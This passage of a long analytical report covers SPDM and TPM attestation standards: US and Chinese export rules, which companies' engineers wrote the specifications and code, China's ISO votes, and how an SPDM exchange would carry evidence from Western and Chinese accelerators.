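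This affiliates rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS (2025) suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension until 10 January 2027, when the rule will return unless BIS acts again. China's commerce ministry extended its own suspension of export controls on 16 American organisations by two months from 10 November 2026. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities for two months* (2026) attributes this to trade talks with the United States. The matching timetables suggest that the American rule also depends on those talks.

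The affiliates rule would probably have little effect on drafting SPDM or TPM specifications. Material that meets the two conditions is outside the export regulations no matter who receives it, so engineers don't need to check who owns a colleague's employer. Ownership would matter for things the exemption doesn't cover, such as test boards, detailed chip designs and private help with a product.

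### China's draft controls

Chinese engineers may soon need to consider China's export rules as well. On 16 October 2026 China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

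Both countries exempt published material from their export rules. The American exemption also covers unpublished material meant for a public standard, whereas the Chinese one, as reported, covers material that is already public. If attestation for computing clusters fell under one of the 23 technologies, a Huawei engineer might have to register an unpublished proposal before showing it to DMTF. It is unclear whether cluster attestation falls under any of them, because SPDM has no direct connection with AI models.

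### The case for the exemption and the case against

BIS defends the exemption on national security grounds, arguing that leaving standards to other countries is far more dangerous than releasing a limited amount of low-level technology. American companies had stopped sharing information in meetings that listed firms attended, and standards bodies had begun to see the United States as a poor place to meet. The Semiconductor Industry Association had warned that Chinese organisations might respond with "Chinese-first" standards, which other countries would have to accommodate because China's market is so large. American companies would then have to design products to standards they had not helped write.

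Commenters made two further arguments that apply well to attestation. A listed firm that cannot participate might not disclose security flaws it finds in other companies' products. It would also have no reason to promise fair patent licences, and could demand any terms it liked for a patent the standard needed.

The evidence for this is weaker than BIS's confidence suggests. It is mostly comments from companies and standards organisations that wanted looser rules, and BIS gave no count of the firms that had withdrawn or the proposals that had failed as a result.

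The best argument against the exemption is that it may be hard to enforce. Those who release the material classify it themselves and judge whether it serves a standard that will be published. The 2020 and 2022 rules still required them to keep records under the export regulations, but the 2024 rule removed that duty by taking qualifying releases outside the regulations. Investigators may find it hard to establish afterwards what an engineer told Huawei, or why.

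Participants also often share technology that never reaches the final standard, as the Linux Foundation acknowledges. Listed companies could learn from rejected designs and from their competitors' explanations of what went wrong. BIS warns that adversarial countries coordinate and subsidise their companies' work in standards bodies, so some participants would probably use such opportunities.

The government still has the better argument on attestation protocols. The finished specifications are public, and their security should not depend on hiding the message format from Huawei. Export controls still cover the design files and advanced chips that would help a rival build a better accelerator. The loss of records is the more serious objection, but BIS could address much of it by requiring companies to keep a brief record of which unpublished files they released and for which standard.

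## Who wrote the specifications and the code

DMTF credits engineers from Lenovo and Alibaba as contributors to SPDM, but none from Huawei, even though Huawei has full voting rights there. Outside DMTF, one Huawei engineer co-wrote two of the IETF's main attestation documents, and another wrote an early SPDM library for the Linux kernel.

### The names in SPDM

The SPDM specification opens with a list of individual contributors and their employers. The table below counts the names in eight of these lists by employer, not nationality.

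| Version | Published | People named | Intel | HPE | NVIDIA | Lenovo | Alibaba | Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0.0 | December 2019 | 24 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1.0 | August 2020 | 24 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2.0 (draft) | August 2021 | 26 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2.1 | June 2022 | 39 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 1.3.0 | June 2023 | 40 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 1.4.0 | May 2025 | 41 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
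| 1.2.4 | December 2025 | 39 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 1.3.3 | December 2025 | 40 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The publication dates of finished versions come from DMTF's release list, where corrections to old versions can appear after a newer version. The NVIDIA column includes an engineer from Mellanox, a network-chip maker that NVIDIA bought in 2020.

Lenovo has taken part from the beginning. Two of the 24 people DMTF credited in version 1.0.0, Patrick Caporale and Masoud Manoo, worked there. DMTF credited the same 24 people in version 1.1.0. In the August 2021 draft of version 1.2.0, it added two Intel engineers but still credited nobody from Alibaba.

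Three Alibaba engineers, Heng Cai, Peng Xiao and Qing Yang, are on the list that DMTF published with version 1.2.1 in June 2022. They may have first appeared in the final version 1.2.0, released in December 2021. They were among 13 people added after the draft, who also included a third Lenovo engineer, Benjamin Lei, and people from Google, NVIDIA and IBM.

The list has barely changed since then. DMTF added one person from Western Digital in version 1.3.0 and one from Solidigm in version 1.4.0. Both companies make storage devices.

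Six of the 41 engineers credited in version 1.4.0 are from Chinese companies, or 15%, up from 8% in version 1.0.0. In March 2026, six of the 29 companies with full voting rights in DMTF were Chinese, a slightly larger share. Alibaba has as many credited engineers as NVIDIA, and Intel has more than Alibaba and Lenovo combined.

The other seven Chinese companies on DMTF's 2026 membership roll, including Huawei, have no credited engineers in any of these lists. Alibaba is therefore the only Chinese accelerator designer with credited contributors.

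The Entity List may explain part of this pattern. Huawei, IEIT Systems and Loongson are listed, while Alibaba and Lenovo have no confirmed listing. DMTF published the first version of SPDM seven months after Huawei was listed, when companies were still unsure what they could say in front of Huawei's engineers. But xFusion, Montage and LeapIO have no credits either, and none of them has a confirmed listing. With so few companies, it is hard to separate the effect of the list from a lack of interest in SPDM.

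Lenovo's credits are also weaker evidence of work done in China, because the company took on many engineers in the United States when it bought IBM's x86 server business in 2014.

### How much the credits can show

DMTF appears to carry names forward from version to version. All 24 people on the 2019 list are still credited in version 1.4.0. Version 1.2.4, published in December 2025, credits the same 39 people as version 1.2.1, published three and a half years earlier. The three Alibaba engineers credited in version 1.4.0 had contributed by June 2022, but they may therefore have done nothing on SPDM since.

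Version 1.4 added quantum-resistant cryptography, a substantial change, but the list of contributors grew by only one name. Either people already on the list did almost all of this work, or the list omits some contributors.

The listed employers are not always current. The August 2021 draft still placed Yuval Itkin at Mellanox, more than a year after NVIDIA had bought the company. DMTF lists Scott Phuong under Cisco, Axiado and Microsoft in version 1.3.3, but only under Cisco and Microsoft in version 1.2.4, published on the same day. DMTF may be recording where he worked while he contributed to each version, or it may have updated the two lists inconsistently. Anyone counting contributors by company has to assign such a person to several employers or choose one.

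A name also doesn't show how much someone contributed. An engineer who drafted a whole chapter gets the same single line as one who sent in a few corrections.

Huawei's absence from the SPDM credits is more informative than Alibaba's continued presence, because names accumulate from version to version. If DMTF had credited a Huawei engineer in an earlier version, the name would probably still be there. Huawei could have sent comments without being credited, but it is unlikely to have been a major author of SPDM.

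### Who added the Chinese algorithms

China's SM algorithms entered SPDM between version 1.1.0 and the August 2021 draft. The references in version 1.1.0 cover only algorithms in common international use, such as RSA and SHA-2. The draft has separate clauses for creating and checking SM2 signatures, and it cites the Chinese national standards for SM2 and SM3. DMTF's change log gives 1 November 2021 as the date of the finished version 1.2.0.

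The algorithms were therefore in the text before any Alibaba engineer was credited. Alibaba may still have proposed them. Thirteen new names appeared within ten months of the draft, so DMTF may update the list in batches, and some of those people could already have been attending meetings. Lenovo was the only Chinese company with credited engineers at the time, but American companies that sell servers in China also had a reason to want the algorithms. Neither the credits nor the references show who proposed them.

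DMTF made the SM2 text more precise between the draft and version 1.2.1. An SM2 signature consists of two numbers, $r$ and $s$, and version 1.2.1 requires a device to write each as 32 bytes and put $r$ first. Two chips that write the numbers differently will reject each other's valid signatures. DMTF added a similar rule for ECDSA, the more widely used signature method, so the SM2 rule may just have been part of a general cleanup, unrelated to the appearance of Alibaba's names in the same period.

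Chinese authors wrote much of the material that SPDM relies on for the SM algorithms. Besides the national standards, the 2021 draft cites an internet document on using these algorithms in TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects most web traffic. Paul Yang of Ant Group, a financial technology company affiliated with Alibaba, wrote it and published it through the independent stream of the internet's document series, so it did not need the IETF's agreement.

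### Huawei's authors at the IETF

Huawei has a much stronger record at the IETF. Wei Pan of Huawei co-wrote the attestation architecture with Birkholz and three others. Pan also co-wrote the draft Concise Reference Integrity Manifest, the proposed format for reference values.

A verifier that reads evidence from both NVIDIA and Huawei chips also needs reference values from both makers, and the manifest would let it read those values in one format. The IETF's Entity Attestation Token has no author from a Chinese company.

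Another Huawei engineer, Liang Xia, co-wrote the IETF's data model for requesting evidence from the TPM in a router or other network device. Huawei is one of the largest makers of network equipment.

Authorship of these documents means more than being listed in the SPDM credits, because each document has only a few authors, who are responsible for its text. It does not give Huawei control, however, because IETF authors have to write what the working group has broadly agreed, even if their employer would prefer something else.

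Huawei's role in writing TCG specifications is harder to judge because TCG publishes many specifications from different work groups, and no single list of names covers them as SPDM's does. The best evidence is Vlasceanu's role as a chair of the group on cyber resilient technologies. A chair has some influence over what a group works on, but it is unclear how much of the text Huawei engineers drafted.

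### SPDM in the Linux kernel

Linux developers post proposed changes, called patches, on public mailing lists. Anyone can contribute without paying a fee or joining a consortium. Each patch carries its author's name, so these records show who did what more clearly than an alphabetical list of contributors does.

Jonathan Cameron, a kernel developer at Huawei, wrote an early SPDM library for Linux. He proposed it in a patch that has a 2021 Huawei copyright notice and adds 1,305 lines, 1,196 of them in the main library file. His notes show the library was still experimental. For example, he was unsure whether to repackage SPDM signatures in the form his code used or change the kernel's cryptographic code instead.

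Other developers continued the work. In June 2024, Lukas Wunner posted an 18-part patch series that still listed Cameron as the author of the SPDM library. *spdm: Introduce library to authenticate devices* (Wunner, 2024) describes the library as supporting versions 1.0 to 1.3. Version 1.3 did not come out until 2023, so someone must have extended the code considerably since 2021, and Cameron may not have written all of it.

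Another version is written in Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors, which is useful for code that reads messages from a device before anyone knows whether the device is genuine. Francis (2026), in *Initial commit of Rust SPDM*, bases the new library on the C version and keeps it compatible with that version. The February 2026 patch was still a request for comments, part of a series of 27. Francis says the C library is in the kernel, but it is unclear whether this means the official kernel or a development version.

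Huawei therefore had an engineer working closely with SPDM by 2021, although the company is not listed in the specification's credits. Publishing the code also avoided much of the uncertainty about export rules.

However, Cameron's library lets a Linux server send the requests that check attached devices, such as a network card or an accelerator. An accelerator needs different code to answer those requests, so the Linux patches are not evidence that Huawei has built SPDM into its Ascend chips.

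### libspdm and KunpengSecL

A chipmaker can get the code for answering requests from libspdm, which DMTF's *libspdm* page describes as its reference implementation of SPDM. A reference implementation is working code that shows how to follow a specification and can be adapted by companies for their own products. The library supports every minor version from 1.0 to 1.4 and the related specification for encrypted sessions. It includes code for carrying SPDM messages over several kinds of connection.

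libspdm grew out of openspdm, which Jiewen Yao of Intel started. Yao has been in the SPDM credits since the August 2021 draft. It is unclear how much code Chinese companies have contributed to libspdm.

Chinese chipmakers can use the SPDM code in any case, because it is open source. A specialist such as Cambricon or Biren could build SPDM into an accelerator without writing the protocol code from scratch, but it would still have to create the hardware that protects the keys and takes the measurements.

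libspdm has build options for SM2, SM3 and SM4, so a Chinese chipmaker would not need to add these national algorithms to the protocol code. But libspdm leaves the cryptographic calculations to a separate library, such as OpenSSL or Mbed TLS. A company using the SM algorithms must choose a library that supports them or supply its own.

Huawei's open-source attestation project, KunpengSecL, is part of openEuler, a Linux distribution that Huawei started. A program on each server collects measurements from that server's TPM and sends them to a central service, which compares them with reference values. The project also covers software in the protected area of Huawei's Kunpeng processors.

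KunpengSecL is a working verifier that Huawei built around TCG's TPM standard. It would be a natural starting point for checking a whole Huawei server, including its accelerators. But Huawei designed it for machines with Kunpeng CPUs, and a TPM's record of how the server started does not prove what firmware is running on an Ascend accelerator inside it.

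## China's part in the ISO standards for TPM and SPDM

China voted for TPM 2.0 when it became an international standard in 2015. TPM 2.0 is the closest precedent for an attestation format that Chinese and Western accelerators could share, because an American-led consortium wrote it and Chinese chipmakers can implement it with China's own SM cryptographic algorithms. Chinese firms built it into products, but there is little sign that verifiers outside China accept evidence signed with the SM algorithms. China has also kept developing its own designs alongside the TPM.

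| Standard | Specification | Published | China's vote | SM algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 11889:2009 | TPM 1.2 | 2009 | Not established | No |
| ISO/IEC 11889:2015 | TPM 2.0 | December 2015 | In favour | Optional |
| ISO/IEC 25706:2026 | SPDM | February 2026 | Not established | Optional |

### The votes of 2009 and 2015

Trusted Computing Group (2009) announced in August 2009 that JTC 1 had published TPM 1.2 as ISO/IEC 11889, but did not report how each country voted. The foreword to ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Trusted Platform Module* (2009) gives only the threshold for publication, approval by at least 75% of the national bodies that voted. Neither source shows whether China approved, opposed or abstained.

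China had reasons to vote against TPM 1.2, though they do not show how it voted. TPM 1.2 relied on RSA for signatures and SHA-1 for hashing, and neither is Chinese. USITO (2014), an office in Beijing that represents American technology companies, reported that China banned the sale of foreign encryption products under rules dating from 1999. Foreign products that contained encryption were legal as long as it was not their "core function". A TPM does little besides cryptography, so a foreign one was probably hard to sell in China. China had also issued specifications for a domestic equivalent, the TCM, in December 2007, according to a diplomatic cable (US Embassy Beijing, 2008).

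The 2015 vote is much better documented. Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library Specification Approved as an ISO/IEC International Standard* (2015) names 23 countries that approved TPM 2.0 in the final ballot, including China, Russia, Japan and the United States. The list comes from the submitter, not the ballot record, but any of those countries could have corrected a false entry. If the list is complete and the 75% threshold still applied, at most seven countries voted against, because 23 approvals out of 31 votes would have been 74%.

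It is unclear whether China attached any comments to its approval. The most detailed public record of objections comes from Germany, which is not among the 23 countries. In October 2014 DIN (2014), the German national standards body, asked again and again for the withdrawal of the proposal. It had three main complaints:

- **Procedure.** TPM 2.0 was so different from the 2009 standard, and so much more complex, that the fast-track process left no room for proper consultation. DIN also questioned whether TCG should keep its right to submit specifications this way.
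- **Control.** The owner of a computer could not switch the TPM off completely and did not control all of its keys. DIN worried that German government computers might end up under somebody else's control.
- **Loose requirements.** Many commands were optional, and there was no minimum length for RSA keys, so a chip with insecure keys could still comply.

China had less reason to worry about control than might be expected of a country trying to reduce its reliance on American technology. It had a domestic alternative for sensitive systems, and TPM 2.0 let its chipmakers use Chinese algorithms within an international standard.

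China had also learned how hard it was to get a purely Chinese standard through ISO. Its wireless security standard, WAPI, won only eight of 25 votes in 2006, according to the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian. It needed 19 to reach the same 75% threshold. Adding Chinese algorithms to a specification that other countries already wanted was much easier.

### How TPM 2.0 made room for Chinese algorithms

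A TPM records how a computer started in a set of registers. Software cannot simply write a value into one of them. Instead, the TPM combines the register's old value $R$ with each new measurement $m$ and stores a hash of the two:

$$R_{\text{new}} = H(R_{\text{old}} \parallel m)$$

The final value therefore depends on every measurement and on their order. The TPM's evidence is a signed copy of these values.

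In TPM 1.2 the hash function $H$ was always SHA-1. In TPM 2.0 it can be any of several functions, and a number in the data identifies which one the chip used. *Supported Hash Algorithms*, part of the documentation for the widely used open-source TPM programs tpm2-tools, gives the number 11 for SHA-256 and 18 for China's SM3. Signature algorithms have numbers too, so a verifier can read the structure of the evidence in the same way whether the chip used Chinese or Western cryptography.

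Trusted Computing Group's *How the TPM will protect computing devices over the next 25 years* calls this "algorithm agility" and describes TPM 2.0 as a library from which chipmakers choose the functions they need. According to the change notes in its *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), TCG later replaced the algorithm definitions in part of the specification with a reference to a separate registry. TCG can therefore update an algorithm's entry without rewriting the rest of the specification.

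According to the change history in the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Algorithm Registry* (2023), TCG changed its references for SM2 and SM4 to Chinese national standards in January 2020. It changed the reference for SM3 to an ISO standard for hash functions, which by then included SM3. TCG used the same flexibility over algorithms in 2026 to add signatures designed to withstand quantum computers.

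The drawback is that two compliant chips may have no algorithm in common. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Trusted platform module library* (2015) gives no guidance on which algorithms suit which uses and sets no level of assurance. tpm2-tools warns users that their TPM may not support every algorithm the tools list. The design decision that left China free to use SM algorithms also led to Germany's complaint about loose requirements.

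The choice of hash algorithm also affects reference values. Identical firmware produces different register values under SHA-256 and SM3, so a verifier that has only SHA-256 reference values cannot check a chip that reports in SM3, even if it can parse every field in the message. Someone has to calculate and publish a second set of values.

### The Greater China forum and Kai Chen

TCG launched its Greater China forum in December 2009, four months after announcing the first ISO standard. According to Trusted Computing Group (2009), the forum was meant to define "region-specific requirements" and provide technical input on standards, and its members could discuss both in their own languages. Support for China's national algorithms is an obvious example of such a requirement.

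The best evidence that the forum influenced TPM 2.0 is the credit its co-chair, Kai Chen, receives in his Cloud Security Alliance biography. According to the biography, he also co-chaired a cybersecurity working group at USITO from 2007 to 2015 and led its discussions on Chinese security policy and standards. His work on TCG's specification and his work on the Chinese rules that made it hard to sell therefore overlapped for about seven years.

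USITO complained about those rules in an April 2014 submission to the US government. It reported that China was forcing state-owned banks and telecoms companies to adopt Chinese encryption, and that the latest bank card specifications allowed only Chinese algorithms in the state-owned banks' systems. USITO asked Washington to challenge the requirements. With TPM 2.0, foreign chipmakers could instead add the SM algorithms to a standard product and try to have it certified in China.

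This evidence makes it plausible that Chen and the forum brought the SM algorithms into TPM 2.0, but does not prove it. A speaker or his employer usually supplies a biography of this kind, and this one lists him as chairing the forum from 2008, a year before TCG announced the forum. It is also unclear who drafted the SM text. Chinese chipmakers, Microsoft, Intel and AMD all had reasons to want it.

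By 2016 the Trusted Computing Group (TCG) had good relations with Chinese officials. That May, five days before Huawei joined its board, TCG held a conference in Beijing with the trusted computing group of TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. TCG's *2016 International Trusted Computing and Cloud Security Summit* (2016) lists talks by a TC260 official on China's national standards and by Nationz, a Chinese maker of security chips, on SM algorithms in ISO/IEC 11889. Inspur, Huawei, AMD and Microsoft also sent speakers.

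### Chinese products and foreign verifiers

China kept its own designs. The TCM, or Trusted Cryptography Module, does much the same job as a TPM but uses Chinese algorithms. The TPCM, or Trusted Platform Control Module, runs before the main processor and checks the first firmware itself, whereas a TPM waits for the processor to send it measurements. By 2016 TC260 had published three related national standards, covering the cryptographic platform, the motherboard's interfaces and connections to a network. It is still developing this line of standards, and in July 2025 it announced a revision of the national specification for trusted computing in servers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Standardisation Administration issued plan for the revision of recommended national standard*.

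Some Chinese manufacturers supported the TPM and the Chinese designs in the same product. *Summary of 2016 International Trusted Computing and Cloud Security Summit* (garyduan, 2016), a blogger's notes from the Beijing conference, describes servers from Datang Gohigh that worked with both the TCM and TPM 2.0. A professor from Wuhan University told the audience that Huawei had released a server in 2013 that supported both. The developer of NeoKylin, a Chinese operating system, had adopted TPM 2.0 and its standard software.

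There was also some cross-border cooperation. A Microsoft engineer demonstrated a small computer whose Nationz TPM 2.0 chip protected the key identifying the device to Microsoft's Azure cloud, so American software could evidently use a Chinese security chip. But the blogger's notes do not include the algorithms the chip used or any mention of a verifier checking the device's firmware. If the chip used RSA and SHA-256, the demonstration would show nothing about SM evidence.

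To accept SM evidence from a Chinese TPM, the operator of a foreign verifier would have to add code that checks SM2 signatures, reference values calculated with SM3, and a trust anchor for the Chinese chipmaker. Open-source software can supply the code. The reference values are more work, but any firmware maker could calculate them. As with any attestation protocol, the operator decides whether to add the trust anchor.

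A chip that supports both families of algorithms could avoid the first two difficulties by giving foreign customers evidence that uses SHA-256 and RSA. This would help a manufacturer selling in both China and the West, but Western and Chinese verifiers would receive different evidence from the same hardware, with little in common beyond the message layout.

It is unclear whether any cloud company outside China accepts SM-signed TPM evidence in normal operation, or whether Chinese government buyers accept evidence from a foreign TPM. Work on Chinese standards has continued, which suggests that TPM 2.0 did not replace the domestic designs where Chinese rules favour them.

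### SPDM becomes ISO/IEC 25706

When TPM 2.0 was approved in 2015, Microsoft recommended the PAS procedure as a template for future security standards. DMTF used the same procedure for SPDM. The resulting ISO/IEC standard is 220 pages long and combines four DMTF specifications: the main protocol, one for sending SPDM over MCTP (a protocol for managing components inside a server), and two for encrypted messages. Its signature rules cover SM2, so the Chinese algorithms that DMTF had already put into SPDM are part of the international standard.

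The foreword does not record how any country voted. The standard came out five months before ISO's due date of 13 July 2026, so the ballot probably did not cause a long dispute. China may still have objected, since one country's objection would not have held up a standard that most others supported.

Even a country that votes has limited power over the text. Germany's comments on TPM 2.0 quote the JTC 1 rules for cases where the consortium that submitted a standard also maintains it. The consortium must respond to problems that national bodies raise, but it decides on changes under its own procedures. If JTC 1 has made the same arrangement for SPDM, China can vote on a new edition and send in comments, but only DMTF can rewrite it. Lenovo, Huawei and Alibaba would then have more direct influence through their DMTF memberships than through China's national body.

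It is unclear whether China has adopted ISO/IEC 25706 as a national standard. ISO standards are voluntary, and voting for one does not commit a country to adopting it nationally. To adopt it, China would have to issue its own version with a national number beginning with GB or GB/T, and ten months is a short time for that.

### The Chinese national committees

If China adopts SPDM, the work will probably fall to either TC28, which covers information technology in general, or TC260, which covers cybersecurity.

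TC28 includes representatives of Hygon and Phytium, two chipmakers that are not on DMTF's membership roll. SESEC's *Composition Plan of the 5th National Technical Committee on Information Technology Standardization*, published by a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists 114 people, including others from Huawei, Alibaba Cloud, Lenovo, H3C, Inspur, Baidu and Tencent. Cambricon, Biren, Moore Threads and MetaX are missing from both TC28 and DMTF.

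The committee is much closer to the state than a consortium is. Its chairman and three of its five vice-chairmen come from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and a fourth comes from the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. More than ten of the 114 people represent military bodies.

AMD and Microsoft are also members of TC28, through their Chinese subsidiaries. Foreign companies have not always had such access. ANSI (2008), the American national standards body, noted that China treated the local subsidiaries of multinationals as foreign and restricted their membership of national committees. In 2014 USITO complained that many Chinese security standards bodies admitted foreign firms only as observers, without votes. The AMD and Microsoft representatives appear as members on the TC28 list, but their voting rights are not specified there.

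TC28 is closely involved in China's work at JTC 1. Reporting on the committee's 2025 meeting, SESEC (2025) says that China had led 69 JTC 1 standards since 2021, up from 32 in the previous five years, on subjects including cybersecurity and cloud computing. China had also proposed 57 new projects, some of them on connecting IT equipment. Neither SESEC's account of these statistics nor the membership list mentions SPDM.

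TC260 may be the more likely committee because it already handles China's trusted computing standards and has links with SC 27, the JTC 1 subcommittee for security. More than 30 experts from SC 27 and a related subcommittee attended TC260's September 2025 meeting, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC260 2nd Standardization Week 2025 Held in Kunming*. Germany, for comparison, has assigned its work on the TPM standard to its national committee for information security. But SESEC does not mention SPDM in its report on TC260 either, so it is unclear which committee, if any, has taken it up.

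The choice may matter less than it seems, because the committees share people. Liu Xiangang, TC28's secretary-general, was deputy secretary of TC260 in 2016 and spoke at TCG's Beijing conference. He works for the China Electronics Standardization Institute, a DMTF partner organisation, so DMTF has a contact close to the centre of China's standards system if it wants China to adopt SPDM.

### What the TPM precedent predicts

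The history of the TPM makes it likely that China will tolerate SPDM and that some Chinese chipmakers will use it. China approved the TPM, an American-led attestation standard, once it could use Chinese algorithms, and SPDM already supports those algorithms. The history also suggests that China will develop a domestic alternative in parallel, and that Chinese government customers will prefer evidence based on SM algorithms.

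China's part in the ISO standards is a poor basis for predicting that Western verifiers will accept evidence from Chinese accelerators. Eleven years after the 2015 vote, there is no clear example of Western verifiers accepting evidence even from a Chinese TPM, which is a simpler device.

Accelerators also pose a harder problem than TPMs. A TPM is often a separate chip, so a Chinese server maker can fit one from a German supplier for export and a Chinese one for the home market. An accelerator's root of trust is normally inside the accelerator, so a foreign customer who distrusts Huawei cannot get an Ascend processor with another company's root of trust without a major redesign.

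Commercial incentives also differ. Lenovo and other Chinese manufacturers sell computers worldwide, and many of their foreign customers expect a TPM. Chinese accelerator makers sell mainly in China, so they face less of this pressure. That could change if Chinese cloud companies offered Ascend capacity to foreign customers who wanted proof of what their models were running on.

Politics has also changed since China approved TPM 2.0. TCG and TC260 were on good enough terms to hold a joint conference a year after the approval, but three years later the United States put Huawei on the Entity List. Huawei and many other Chinese technology companies are now under American export restrictions. ISO/IEC had the 2015 TPM standard under review in April 2026, and DIN's *Informationstechnik* (2026) lists a draft replacement dated September 2026. China's national body will be able to vote on the draft,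 and its vote may soon show whether China's attitude has changed.

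## How SPDM would carry evidence from two makers' chips

A single verifier could request evidence from a Western and a Chinese accelerator using the same SPDM messages in the same order. It would need code for two signature methods and two hash functions, but almost every field would be in the same place. Interpreting the measurements would be harder, because each maker decides what to measure and how to number the results. A verifier might read a chip's evidence without error and still be unable to identify the firmware it describes.

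### A hypothetical pair of accelerators

This example uses two hypothetical accelerators. The Western one signs with ECDSA on the P-384 elliptic curve and hashes with SHA-384. The Chinese one signs with SM2 and hashes with SM3. Both support SPDM 1.4 and can sign their measurements. The Western combination is realistic, since NVIDIA (2025) lists both algorithms for network devices that answer SPDM requests.

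In the example, the verifier sends every request and the accelerators only respond. In a real data centre, software on the server would usually send the requests and pass the responses to a verifier elsewhere.

### Version, capabilities and algorithms

The verifier starts with a four-byte GET_VERSION request. It always marks this request as version 1.0 so that old and new devices can both read it. The device replies with a list of the versions it supports, and the verifier should choose the newest one they both support. Both runs use version 1.4.

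A verifier can also work with a chip that supports only an older version of SPDM, but both must then use only that version's features. SPDM added the SM algorithms in version 1.2, so a Chinese chip that had only version 1.1 could not use SM2. Old versions stay in use for a long time, and NVIDIA's network devices still use version 1.1.

The next request, GET_CAPABILITIES, and its reply are normally 20 bytes each. Each message gives the largest message its sender can receive, flags for the features the sender supports, and the longest time the sender may take over a cryptographic operation. It gives this time as the exponent $x$ in $2^x$ microseconds, so an exponent of 20 means about one second. The two accelerators may give different times, and the verifier has to allow for both.

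The flags also show how much attestation a device offers. A device may have certificates but no measurements, or send measurements that it cannot sign. The only messages DMTF requires every device to support are those for version, capabilities and algorithms. A maker can therefore truthfully claim SPDM support for a chip that cannot prove anything about itself.

In NEGOTIATE_ALGORITHMS, the verifier lists the algorithms it can handle. The main lists are four-byte fields in which each bit stands for one algorithm. Counting from zero, bit 7 of the signature field stands for P-384 and bit 9 for SM2. In the hash field, bit 1 stands for SHA-384 and bit 6 for SM3. The verifier sets all four bits and sends the same request to both accelerators. A test procedure in SANBlaze's *SPDM V1 4* already offers all four algorithms, and many others, in one request.

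Each accelerator replies with one signature algorithm and one hash function from the lists. The two runs first differ at this step, where the Western chip selects P-384 and SHA-384 and the Chinese chip selects SM2 and SM3.

If a verifier did not support the SM algorithms, the Chinese chip would reply with zeros to show that the two sides have no algorithms in common, and it should then answer later requests with an error. The verifier would never receive a certificate or a signed measurement.

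The accelerator also reports which hash function it uses for its measurements. This can differ from the hash function used in the rest of the exchange, and the verifier's request has no field for choosing it. A Chinese maker could therefore build a chip that signs with SM2 but reports its firmware measurements as SHA-384 hashes, which would suit verifiers that have only SHA-384 reference values. In the example, the Chinese chip uses SM3 for both the measurements and the rest of the exchange.

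Some accelerators might support both families of algorithms. SPDM lets the device choose when several algorithms match, and DMTF sets no rule for the choice. A verifier that wanted a P-384 signature from such a chip should therefore offer only P-384. To get an SM2 signature as well, it would have to start a new connection and offer only SM2, because SPDM allows the device exactly one signature algorithm per connection.

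### Certificates

The verifier next sends GET_DIGESTS. The device returns a hash of each certificate chain it can use with the chosen algorithms. Each hash is 48 bytes for the Western chip and 32 for the Chinese one. If a hash matches a chain the verifier has already stored, it can skip the download. Otherwise it sends GET_CERTIFICATE and reads the chain in one or more pieces.

Both chains start with a length and a hash of the root certificate, followed by the certificates in X.509 format, which websites also use. The two chains use different types of public key, so the verifier's certificate software must recognise both SM2 and P-384 keys.

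Identifying the model of chip that responded may be harder. DMTF defines a field for the manufacturer, product name and serial number but only recommends using it, so a maker can put this information elsewhere in the certificate or leave it out. A verifier needs the model to look up reference values, so it might need special code for each maker.

Some chips have more complicated chains, in which the maker certifies a permanent device key and the chip uses that key to create further certificates when it starts. The chip can derive the keys in those certificates partly from a measurement of its firmware, so changing the firmware changes the keys. The certificates may also describe the firmware, but SPDM does not define how.

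### The challenge

The 44-byte CHALLENGE request contains a four-byte header, a 32-byte nonce and eight bytes for the verifier's own use. The header specifies which certificate chain the device should use and whether to include a summary hash of its measurements.

The reply contains a hash of the certificate chain, a second 32-byte nonce chosen by the device, the summary hash, a copy of the verifier's eight bytes, and the signature. Each signature consists of two numbers and takes 96 bytes with P-384 but 64 with SM2, which uses a smaller curve. If the verifier asks for a summary of all measurements and the device adds no data of its own, the whole reply is 238 bytes from the Western chip and 174 from the Chinese one.

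The signature covers far more than the reply. Let $A$ be the six messages about version, capabilities and algorithms, $B$ the messages about certificates, and $C$ the challenge and its reply without the signature. The device joins these together and signs them with its private key $sk$:

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk}(A \parallel B \parallel C)$$

The device also includes a fixed label when it signs, so nobody can pass off a signature on a challenge as a signature on measurements. The verifier builds its own copy of $A \parallel B \parallel C$ from the messages it sent and received. If someone who controls the connection deletes P-384 from the verifier's list to force the device to use a weaker algorithm, the verifier's copy won't match the device's, and the signature check will fail.

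Because the nonce is part of $C$, an old reply cannot match a new challenge. An attacker who has recorded $q$ earlier replies could succeed only if the verifier happened to repeat one of those nonces. For random 32-byte nonces, the probability is at most

$$\frac{q}{2^{256}}$$

With a trillion recordings, this is less than $10^{-65}$. The device's own nonce instead stops a verifier from dictating every byte that the device signs. A verifier that could do this might trick the device into signing something harmful.

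A remote verifier must choose the nonce itself. If the server chose it, the server's operator could send an old recording undetected. *Support SPDM challenge*, a patch proposed for the Linux kernel in February 2026, lets software outside the kernel supply the nonce, so a server could use one from the verifier. The patch also keeps a copy of every message in the exchange, which the verifier would need because it cannot check the signature without all the data the device signed.

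### Signed measurements

The verifier now sends GET_MEASUREMENTS. It can request the number of measurements the device has, a single measurement, or all of them. A request for signed measurements is 45 bytes long and contains a new 32-byte nonce.

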